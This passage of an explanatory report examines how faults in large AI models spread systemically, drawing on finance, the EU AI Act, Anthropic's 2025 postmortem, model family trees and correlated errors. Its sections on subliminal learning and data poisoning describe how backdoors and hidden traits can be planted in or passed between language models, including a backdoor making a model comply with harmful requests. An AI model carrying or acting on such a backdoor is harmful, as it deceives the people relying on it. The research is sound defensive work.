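# How risk spreads from large-scale AI systems, and whether prevention can govern it

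## What makes a risk from an AI system systemic?

A general-purpose AI model is one that people can adapt to many tasks and that other companies build products on. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots. The organisation that develops such a model and makes it available is its provider, and those that build on it, adapt it or use it are downstream organisations. Because many products can depend on one model, a fault in it can cause harm in otherwise unrelated places. Researchers and legislators call this possibility systemic risk, a term they took from banking. It means the risk that a whole system fails or suffers serious harm, rather than just one of its parts.

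In an invented example, a bank, a hospital and a recruitment agency use the same language model to summarise documents. After the provider installs an update, the model sometimes drops the word "not" from long texts. The bank's summary of a loan application wrongly records that the applicant defaulted on an earlier debt. In the hospital's summary of a referral letter, a warning not to give penicillin becomes a recommendation to give it. The recruitment agency loses candidates because their summaries wrongly list them as needing a visa.

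The update is a common shock, which is a single event that affects many organisations at once because they share a component. It can affect the bank, the hospital and the recruiter even if they have no dealings with each other.

Now suppose that the model works, but each organisation makes its own mistake. The bank sets a threshold wrongly, the hospital's scanner cuts off the last page, and the recruiter writes a careless instruction. These harms are independent. If each organisation has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious error in any month, all three go wrong in the same month about once in a million months. If the only source of error is the shared model, and it fails with the same 1 in 100 chance, all three go wrong together once in a hundred months. The average number of organisations harmed per month is 0.03 in both cases, but the shared model makes it more likely that all three are harmed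 at once, when there may be no unaffected hospital to take the patients.

Contagion occurs when harm passes from one affected organisation to the next. Suppose that only the bank uses the faulty model, and the bank reports the false default to a credit register. The recruiter, whose own software is sound, checks the register and turns down a nurse because of the default. The hospital that wanted to hire her then runs short of staff. Neither the recruiter nor the hospital used the model, and fixing it will not correct the register. A common shock can also start contagion at many organisations.

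### Who can see and change what

In this story, anyone's ability to notice or fix the fault depends on their place in the AI supply chain, which runs from data, computing power and model to product and user. EU law calls this the "value chain".

The provider chooses and filters the training data, and organisations further down the supply chain know only what the provider documents. Much of the computing power belongs to a few large technology firms, which influence who can train a model at this scale but not what another developer's model learns. The component that organisations share may also be ordinary software beneath the model. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) cites a count of 97 Python modules on which TensorFlow, a widely used toolkit for building models, depended. It also cites a demonstration that a flaw in a single library could crash applications built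 with TensorFlow.

The provider trains and tests the model and decides when to update it. Its control over how other organisations use the model depends largely on how they get access. Many customers use an application programming interface (API), through which their software sends queries to a model that stays under the provider's control. According to Brown, this arrangement lets the provider restrict uses by technical as well as legal means, while the customer may lack the expertise to monitor the risks or to correct errors in the underlying model. A hospital that uses the model to write summaries can reword its instructions, check the summaries by hand or stop using them, but only the provider can repair the model, and one repair then serves every customer.

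Control shifts if the provider hands over the model itself and the customer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the customer's own data. The customer can then change the model, if it keeps the staff to do so, but it still needs to know how the provider trained and tested the original. The provider knows less about the modified model. Brown relays a proposal from Stanford researchers that developers should notify all downstream users when they update or withdraw a model. He points out that somebody would first have to keep track of those users, which isn't easy when people can download a model without telling its developer.

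The chain may have more links than this. A software firm can buy components from several suppliers, combine them and sell the result, so the hospital's contract is with a company that did not develop the model either. The loan applicant at the end of the chain sees only her own refusal, cannot compare it with anyone else's, and may not know that a model contributed to it. Because the people who are harmed first are often badly placed to trace the cause, Brown wants channels that carry fault reports back up the chain as well as information down it.

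### The definition from finance

In *What Is Systemic Risk*, Kaufman and Scott (2003) define the term as the risk that "an entire system" breaks down, as opposed to its "individual parts or components". The evidence of such a breakdown is that most or all of the parts move together. They find the term used for three ideas. The first is a macroshock, which does large damage to most of an economy almost simultaneously. Definitions of this type usually don't specify how the damage reaches particular firms. The second is a chain reaction, in which Bank A defaults on a payment to Bank B; if B's loss is larger than its capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), B defaults on Bank C, and so on. Only Bank A needs to have suffered the original shock. The third is reassessment, in which one bank fails and creditors who cannot yet tell which others are in danger pull their money out of any bank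 that looks similar.

Somewhat confusingly, Kaufman and Scott use "common shock" to mean reassessment, and the faulty update is closer to what they call a macroshock. Reassessment could also happen in the invented case. If newspapers reported the hospital's error, the provider's other customers might all switch the model off in the same week, including those for whom it worked well.

Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, quotes an earlier definition by Kaufman in which one event sets off "a series of successive losses along a chain" of institutions or markets. He compares it with two competing definitions and finds that the three share only a trigger and a chain of bad economic consequences. His own working definition adds that the chain must make capital more expensive or harder to get. This addition matters for AI because it ties systemic risk to what the system provides to others rather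 than to the number of firms that fail. By that standard, a model's errors at one bank, one hospital and one recruiter are not yet systemic. They would come closer if most hospitals in a region used the model and patients could no longer get treatment.

A strict reading of the chain also leaves out the faulty update, which reaches everyone at once and need not spread from one user to another. *Systemic Risk* (De Bandt and Hartmann, 2000), a survey published by the European Central Bank, covers both cases. Its narrow sense of the term covers contagion, where trouble moves in sequence from one institution or market to others, and its broad sense adds severe shocks that hurt many institutions at once. *On the origin of systemic risk* (Montagna, Torri and Covi, 2020) likewise distinguishes contagion between banks from shocks that arrive through similar exposures. The broad sense is more useful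 for AI because a shared model can do widespread damage without any chain between its users.

Contagion is hard to tell from a common shock after the event, even in banking, with its long records. De Bandt and Hartmann found that many tests for contagion did not control for all the wider economic conditions that might explain why banks failed together. Schwarcz cites one study that attributes between a third and a half of bank failures in the Great Depression to contagion and chains of illiquidity, and another that attributes most failures to causes within the banks themselves. The remedy depends on which cause is at work. De Bandt and Hartmann note that an emergency loan to a single bank could halt contagion early, whereas a shock to the whole economy normally calls for economy-wide measures. In the invented case, correcting the credit register would halt the contagion, but the common shock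 would end only when the model was fixed or withdrawn.

### The definition in EU law

*Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, a chapter from about six years after Kaufman and Scott's article, found the term "systemic risk" still "vague and amorphous". The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) nevertheless defines it for AI in Article 3(65), and places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk.

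Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, break the article down into three elements, all of which a risk must meet:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that equal or surpass those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large.
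- It can spread at scale across the value chain.

A model that drops the word "not" could clearly meet the last of these conditions, and with enough customers it could also meet the one about impact. It might not meet the requirement of specificity. On the reading that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others, and older models may well misread documents just as often. The definition might then exclude the bank, the hospital and the recruiter. Hacker and colleagues call it too narrow because of results like this.

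Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act mainly concerns what has been called "vertical" diffusion, the spread of risk from a model down into the services that companies build on it. The spread of harm among users is instead the concern of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Act does mention contagion in Recital 110, part of the preamble that explains the articles, which lists among the risks a "chain reaction" that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community. The recital also says that systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach.

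### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria for judging whether a risk is systemic, none of which depends on how advanced a model is. They drew these criteria from definitions used in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. The first is scale, meaning that the harm affects a large part of a system. The second is collective harm, which is damage to a social or institutional function that can exceed the sum of what individuals suffer. The third is irreversibility. The fourth is complexity, meaning that connections between the parts let a failure cascade in ways that nobody can fully predict.

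Hacker and colleagues apply the criteria to hallucinations, the confident-sounding false statements that language models produce. ChatGPT wrongly connected a Norwegian man with the murder of children. This seriously harmed him, but such cases may not amount to systemic risk if they remain exceptional. If plausible falsehoods became so common that people stopped trusting sources of information, including evidence in court, correcting individual statements would no longer undo the damage, and Hacker and colleagues would count the risk as systemic.

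The criteria have no numerical thresholds, so applying them takes considerable judgement. Hacker and colleagues apply them to large-scale discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage, and find that all three qualify as systemic. A sceptic could fairly ask whether the criteria exclude any widespread harm.

They also distinguish four levels at which such a risk can arise.

| Level | How the failure arises | Example |
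| --- | --- | --- |
| Single model | Many organisations adopt the same model or platform | Bias in a leading language model distorts hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Several models | Different models fail in step, for instance because their training data or designs are alike | Institutions with similar models react alike under stress and make market swings worse |
| Model and platform | A large platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces | The chatbot Grok produced intimate images of people without their consent, at scale, on the social network X |
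| Model and institution | An institution builds a model into decisions with high stakes | Predictive policing systems carry historical bias into decisions about where police resources go |

Of these examples, only the Grok one describes a specific event. The biased language model is hypothetical, and the market example describes a mechanism but no specific case in which AI models triggered it.

The level at which a failure occurs does not determine how it spreads. The faulty update belongs to the single-model level and acts as a common shock. At the level of several models, failures are typically correlated, meaning that systems fail on the same cases or at the same time more often than they would by chance. Hacker and colleagues also place parallel or coordinated failures among many autonomous AI systems at this level, so contagion can occur there too.

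### Prevention, response and resilience

A preventive control is a measure in place before a harmful event that makes the event less likely or limits how many people or organisations it can reach. For example, the provider might test each update on sentences with negations, or give it to a few customers first. Incident response is the work of detecting, stopping, reversing, reporting and repairing harm once it has begun. Here the provider would restore the old version and warn its customers, and the hospital would recheck every summary since Monday night. Resilience is the ability to keep working through a failure and to recover from it. The hospital has some resilience if its doctors can go back to reading the letters themselves.

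In finance, De Bandt and Hartmann similarly distinguish "ex ante" policies, such as regulation and supervision, from "ex post" crisis management, such as emergency lending by a central bank.

Responding to a failure can require proactive work, so the common description of prevention as proactive and response as reactive is not quite accurate. The hospital has to write its fallback procedure and train its staff months before any failure. This preparation takes effect only when a failure occurs, and it does nothing to make a bad update less likely.

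Bank capital further blurs the line between prevention and resilience. A bank builds it up in advance, and it absorbs losses during a crisis. Kaufman and Scott note that a bank with enough capital to survive the losses passed to it also stops the cascade, so the capital that makes one bank resilient protects the next. Their example is Continental Illinois, a large American bank that failed in 1984 while nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or loans to it. The government protected all its creditors. Congressional staff later calculated that, without this protection, a loss of sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, would have wiped out the capital of only 27 of those banks. A loss of ten cents would have caused none to fail. The calculation covers only direct losses from one failure, so it doesn't show what would happen if a shock hit every bank at once. Kaufman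 and Scott add that the faster losses spread, the less time anyone has to build protection after a shock, and the more they need beforehand.

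## How does a fault in one model reach many organisations?

How fast a fault spreads, and whether anyone can reverse the spread, depends on what the affected organisations share. Some use a model that runs on the provider's servers. Others hold their own copy of the model, or have trained a different model on its answers. Two providers may also have trained on the same corrupted text, or rely on the same cloud. In *Governing General Purpose AI*, a policy brief from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, Maham and Küspert warn that one model's shortcomings could spread to thousands of downstream systems. The evidence for this possible reach varies a good deal between these routes.

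### A hosted model that fails or changes

When customers use a model through the provider's API, a bad update or a wrong setting affects them as soon as it goes live. They know within minutes if the model stops answering, but weeks can pass before anyone is sure that its answers have become slightly worse.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case of this second kind. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run the Claude models made some answers worse without taking the service down.

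The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing that unexpectedly raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used the coding tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one message went to a wrong server, the user's next message was likely to go there too.

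The second fault was a wrong setting, which Anthropic introduced on 25 August and reversed on 2 September. It occasionally made a model put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third came from new code for choosing the next word of an answer, which exposed a hidden bug that sometimes made the system discard the most probable word. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the code from that model on 4 September. It withdrew the code from Opus 3 only on 12 September, after noticing user complaints consistent with the bug.

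Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late August. The first fault had been active for 30 days when the company deployed a fix on 4 September, and the fix did not reach all customers on Amazon's cloud until 18 September. Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and tries changes on small "canary" groups before releasing them widely, but these checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

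A customer would have found the fault even harder to notice. Suppose a hospital had tested Sonnet 4 in mid-August with 50 questions. If each question had an independent 0.8% chance of going to a wrong server, the chance that at least one did would have been about one in three. Sticky routing would have made the test even less informative, because a tester who started on a healthy server would probably have stayed there.

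A notice on 9 September gave customers the dates of the faults but described the share of affected Sonnet 4 requests only as "a small percentage". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted the notice the same day. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced on 12 September that the company had found the root causes, and the postmortem gave the exact shares five days later. A hospital that had used Sonnet 4 for its summaries would then have known which weeks were affected, but it could not have worked out from a percentage which summaries to recheck.

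The faults reached only some users of the same models. Customers can also get Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and neither the second nor the third fault affected those platforms. The first did, but the share of Sonnet 4 requests it misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. How far a fault in a hosted model spreads therefore depends on where the model runs as well as which model it is.

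A provider that hosts a model can remove a fault for all its customers at once, as OpenAI did when it rolled back an update to its model GPT-4o in 2025, but this does not correct answers that customers have already filed or acted on.

### Copied weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. If the developer publishes them, other organisations can download the model and fine-tune or quantise it. Quantising stores the weights less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Each derived version starts with the original's flaws, and further training may not remove them.

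*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces such copies through the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. It uses the stated links between models to draw family trees. One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, which has 146 descendants over five generations. Only 18 of them derive directly from IBM's model. The ten largest trees grow slowly at first, then rapidly, and then level off. A flaw in a popular model could therefore spread for months through the work of developers who have no contact with the company that made the model.

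The study measured what the records contain, such as licences, languages and documentation. It shows how a flaw could pass from one model to another, but it did not test the models for inherited flaws. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models do inherit weaknesses in safety training from the original model.

A downstream organisation's ability to notice an inherited flaw depends partly on what it knows about the model's ancestry, and Laufer and colleagues found that derived models come with less of this information than their parents. About 67% of all the models had a "model card", the document that describes a model's use, limits and risks. A parent model's card was on average roughly twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. About 30% of derived models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which suggests that nobody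 had written much for that model.

Licences also changed in about 15% of the 320,065 parent-child links for which the study could compare them, usually from restrictive to permissive. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, forbids certain uses and requires developers to pass its terms on. When a derived model had a different licence, it was most often one of two standard licences without these provisions. An organisation that read only the newer licence would not learn which uses the original developer had forbidden.

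Some users cannot trace their model's parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their origins, and proposed reconstructing the models' family trees from their weights.

A developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot change the copies that others hold. Each downstream organisation would have to hear of the flaw, switch to the new version and repeat its own fine-tuning. If several developers are between the original model and the final user, each may have to wait for the one before. On the other hand, a downloaded model stays the same until its holder changes it. The hospital in the invented example would have avoided the bad update if it had run its own copy.

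### Training on another model's output

Developers often train one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written. This method, called distillation, is a cheap way to pass on skills. The student may also learn any false statements in the text, but a careful developer can look for those and delete them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can even pick up a teacher's trait from text that has no visible connection to that trait, an effect they named subliminal learning.

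The experiment had four steps, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out before repeating it:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, say owls, and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about owls.
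4. They ask the student many versions of the question "What is your favourite animal?"

The student often names the same animal as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, they found it for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix.

They also reported a condition, which *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises as teacher and student sharing a base model. Suppose both start with the same weights, and the teacher's preference comes from a small change d in those weights. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and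 d is |Jd|², which cannot be negative. So the step never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, and it usually moves the student closer, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. The argument fails if the two models started from different weights, because d then has no particular meaning for the student.

Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. Much of the argument concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common, low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one of their setups, an untrained Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. A student of a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned them in 50.4% when the test opened with the same standard instruction as the training, but in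 only 12.9% without that instruction. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is a fragile product of LoRA settings.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this. They chose the best learning rate for each size of add-on and found that the smallest add-on transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named cats as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained by full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights. They found that full fine-tuning can also transfer the preference, but only with far more data. For a company that adapts a model with a small add-on to save money, the 87% figure is probably more relevant.

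The shared-base condition is also less strict than it first seemed. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied small open models whose starting weights and training data they could compare. They counted a run as a transfer if the student gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs met this test, and the median gain among those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% met it, with a median gain of 0.8 points among those runs. Strong transfer was rare in this second group but possible, as the largest gain was 61.1 points.

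Other experiments found no transfer of traits between models with different bases. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student of an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. The safest reading is that transfer is much stronger when models share a base, but that using different bases doesn't guarantee protection.

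A preference for owls is harmless, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that such tests cannot show whether the student has acquired the preference or only the concept of the animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tests more consequential traits. A student trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions became better at counting letters, although it stayed far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. A student with a different base model did not improve. The study also reports that backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a certain trigger, can pass between copies of the same model. These are laboratory results with deliberately altered teachers, and they don't show how often commercial models pass on harmful traits this way.

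A downstream organisation would struggle to spot a hidden trait by reading the training data. Tang and colleagues kept only a record of how often the teacher had used each number, then drew new lists at random according to those frequencies. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in the Pythia models and 5–36% in the OLMo models. Ordinary prose may be easier to check, since Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often find traces of the preference there. Once the student has learned the trait, repairing the teacher does not help, and the student's developer has to go back to an earlier version and retrain it on other data.

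### Corrupted training data

A fault can also enter before any model exists. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can plant documents that teach a model unwanted behaviour. This is called data poisoning. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

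*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (essentially, weights). Larger models received more clean text, as is normal practice. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

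The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably damaged text, and the successful backdoors had raised the score by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attack had needed 0.1%, as previously assumed, it would have taken about 600 times as much poisoned text.

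The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model from Meta's Llama family comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results have limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and more complex behaviours may need more documents. A model of 13 billion parameters is also small compared with leading commercial systems. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The study shows that a small number of documents can corrupt a model,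 but it does not show that any product on the market has been corrupted.

Several providers could be affected at once if they gathered the same documents. The experiment makes this plausible, because models trained separately on very different amounts of text all learned the same behaviour. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset.

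Corrupted data spreads slowly at first because a document has no effect until a developer collects it and trains a model on it. After release, the fault reaches customers as quickly as the model does. Ordinary tests may miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, and a downstream organisation usually cannot inspect the training data. Deleting the documents helps only with future models, so the provider has to retrain the existing one or remove what it has learned some other way.

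### Shared software and hosting

Organisations that use different models may still depend on the same software or data centre. The third of Anthropic's faults in 2025 came from a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for Google's TPU chips. Anthropic had to work with the compiler's engineers on a repair. The postmortem reports effects only on Claude, but many developers can use the same compiler. Brown describes flaws in software libraries that could make AI systems misclassify their inputs, so a fault beneath the model need not cause a crash.

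A hosting failure is much easier to see. Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook and Teams, began to fail on 12 November 2026, and the outage lasted about a day. Haranas's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft traced it to a recent server update, a bug that overwhelmed the servers, and an unrelated reduction in capacity. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) cites user reports from 74 countries and territories.

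The consequences went beyond lost email. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that British police forces could not receive crime reports online and that the UK's National Pharmacy Association warned that prescriptions might be late. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses alone at $300 million to $500 million.

The outage also affected companies whose own models had not failed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's connectors, which let a chatbot read a customer's mail and documents in Microsoft 365, stopped working. 24 Канал's *Слідом за Microsoft збої почалися у Claude* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that many people could not log in to Claude around the same time, but nobody yet knew whether the problems were connected.

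AI services that fail at about the same time may not share a cause. On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, all failed within about half an hour. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* found no established common cause. OpenAI blamed a routing error, while SpaceX attributed Grok's failure to an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. The coding tool Cursor, which uses models from several providers, also had problems and cited those at Grok and Claude. Two apparently separate failures therefore reached Cursor's customers through one product.

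Customers usually notice a hosting failure at once but can do little to end it. When Microsoft's servers failed, the company had to repair them itself, and some of its early attempts did not work as expected. A faulty program on customers' own machines can take longer to undo, as with the CrowdStrike security update that crashed Windows computers around the world in 2024.

The table compares the five routes.

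| Route | What travels | How fast | Can a downstream organisation notice? | Can anyone withdraw the fault? | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted model | A bad update, a wrong setting or a breakdown | As soon as the change goes live | An outage at once; slightly worse answers perhaps only after weeks | Yes, the provider can, but earlier answers remain in use | Observed in Claude in 2025 |
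| Copied weights | Flaws of the original model | As fast as others adopt and adapt the copies | Only by testing, and it may not know the model's ancestry | Not centrally; each holder must replace its own copy | Family trees observed; inherited safety weaknesses shown in experiments |
| Training on another model's output | Errors and hidden traits, mostly between models with the same base | One training run per student | Visible errors, yes; hidden traits, rarely | Only by retraining each student | Experiments, with disputes about how robust the effect is |
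| Corrupted training data | False content or a backdoor | Slowly until release, then as fast as the model spreads | Hardly, if the behaviour needs a trigger | Only by retraining or further training, with uncertain success | Experiments on models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| Shared software and hosting | An outage or a software bug | Minutes for an outage; with each installation for a bug | An outage, yes; a silent bug, perhaps not | Usually yes, but only the supplier can repair the component | Observed in Microsoft's outage of November 2026 and in Claude in 2025 |

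## Do organisations that use different models fail together?

A company can buy a second model from another supplier in case its first is faulty, but the second helps only if it still works when the first fails. Both may fail together because the suppliers depend on the same cloud, or because the models make the same mistakes despite being built separately. Researchers call the extreme case a monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same model or on very similar ones. The word comes from agriculture, where one disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if every farmer has planted the same crop.

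### How concentrated is use?

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 UK financial firms in 2024. The three largest suppliers accounted for 44% of the model platforms that the firms reported and 73% of the cloud platforms. If those three had equal shares, two reported platforms picked at random would come from the same one of them about 6% of the time for models and 18% for clouds. Unequal shares would raise both figures. Two banks that have chosen different models may therefore still run them in the same data centres.

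These shares don't measure how much a firm depends on a platform. A bank can report both a platform it is trying out and one it relies on to check every payment. The figures are also old for a market that changes this fast.

Other industries show a similar pattern. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites a claim by HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, that 700 companies used its products in 2021, including over 30% of the Fortune 100. The paper also cites an estimate that only five to ten prominent vendors sold the algorithms colleges use to manage enrolment.

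*The AI Resilience Challenge* (November 2026), by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, calls this kind of dependence concentration and distinguishes it from correlation, in which separate systems fail in similar ways even without a common supplier. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) explains that with correlation there may be no single event that reveals the connection. An insurer might see only a pattern in claims, complaints and lawsuits involving apparently unrelated companies. Teleborsa adds that organisations are also linked in a less obvious way, because AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws, which pushes many organisations to update the same systems at the same time.

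Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* reports that a study commissioned by the insurer Zurich describes using several suppliers as a false security. The evidence is 50 interviews from July to September 2026, 36 with Zurich's own executives and 14 with outside specialists. Interviews can reveal risks that experienced people have noticed, but they cannot measure how often different systems fail together or what this costs. There are, however, measurements of how similar models are.

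### A more accurate tool can leave everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing a tool can do harm even if the tool never breaks down. In its model, two employers each hire one person from the same group of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available. Each employer ranks the candidates using either its own reviewer or an algorithm from a common vendor. The algorithm is more accurate than the reviewers, but it gives both employers the same ranking.

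A simpler example than theirs shows how this can go wrong. Two hospitals each want to hire one nurse. Ada is worth 10 to either hospital, Ben 5 and Carla 3. A ranking is either correct or mistakenly puts Ada last, behind Ben and Carla. Each human reviewer makes this mistake 1 time in 4, independently of the other. The algorithm makes it 1 time in 10.

If both hospitals use the algorithm, they lose Ada whenever it is wrong, which is 1 time in 10. If both use reviewers, the hospital that chooses second takes a fresh look at anyone the first overlooked, so they lose Ada only when both reviewers are wrong, 1 time in 16. The two hires together are worth 14.3 on average with the shared algorithm and about 14.6 with the reviewers.

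Neither hospital has a reason to go back to its reviewer. The table gives the average value of one hospital's hire for each combination of what the two hospitals use.

| This hospital uses | The other uses a reviewer | The other uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own reviewer | 7.28 | 7.04 |
| The algorithm | 7.79 | 7.15 |

Each hospital gets a better result with the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. They end up with 7.15, when they could have had 7.28.

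This depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a faulty ranking instead put Carla first, followed by Ada and Ben. With a shared list, one hospital would hire Carla and the other Ada. With separate reviewers, a hospital would hire Carla if either reviewer made this mistake, which is more likely than a single list being wrong. Sharing a list would then help even if the algorithm were no more accurate than the reviewers.

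Kleinberg and Raghavan give two conditions under which sharing a ranking can do harm. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who comes first, the top candidate on either list must still be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. Second, the employer that chooses second must do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both employers would adopt, even though they would do better in total if neither did. Both conditions hold when the ranking overlooks Ada, but the first fails when it overrates Carla. Both always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings. In the Plackett-Luce model, another standard one, it makes no difference whether employers share a ranking.

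The losses in their examples are mostly small. With three employers, the average value of a hire fell from about 0.552 to 0.551, and in a case with two employers the combined value was about 4% lower. They also constructed cases in which a positive total became negative. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on the loss in a related hiring market and finds that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. If that is right, the average quality of decisions is probably not the main concern.

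### Shared data and shared models

An average can hide a person who gets a bad result everywhere, such as an applicant whom every employer rejects. Bommasani and colleagues call this "outcome homogenisation". They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose that three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants. Independent errors would lead all three to wrongly refuse 0.1% of applicants. If all three actually wrongly refuse 2%, the ratio is 20.

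The highest possible ratio rises as systems make fewer errors. Three identical lenders have a ratio of 100 if each wrongly refuses 10% of applicants, and 10,000 if each wrongly refuses 1%, although the more accurate lenders harm far fewer people. A high ratio therefore shows that the harm falls on the same people, but not that many people are harmed.

Bommasani and colleagues used this measure to test whether systems with a common component tend to fail the same people. They found fairly clear evidence that systems trained on the same data do. On three datasets that researchers use to study algorithmic fairness, sharing data reliably made outcomes more uniform, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for racial groups.

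The team adapted CLIP, a model for images, and RoBERTa, a language model, to various tasks and found that sharing a base model did not always make outcomes more uniform. Failures were more uniform when the team trained only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged base model than when they fine-tuned the model. Two companies that start from the same model may therefore make rather different errors if each fine-tunes it. CLIP and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and the experiments don't cover companies that only write instructions for a hosted chatbot.

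### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

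When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions offered ten answers, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some pairs had an obvious reason to agree, such as belonging to the same family, but others did not. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

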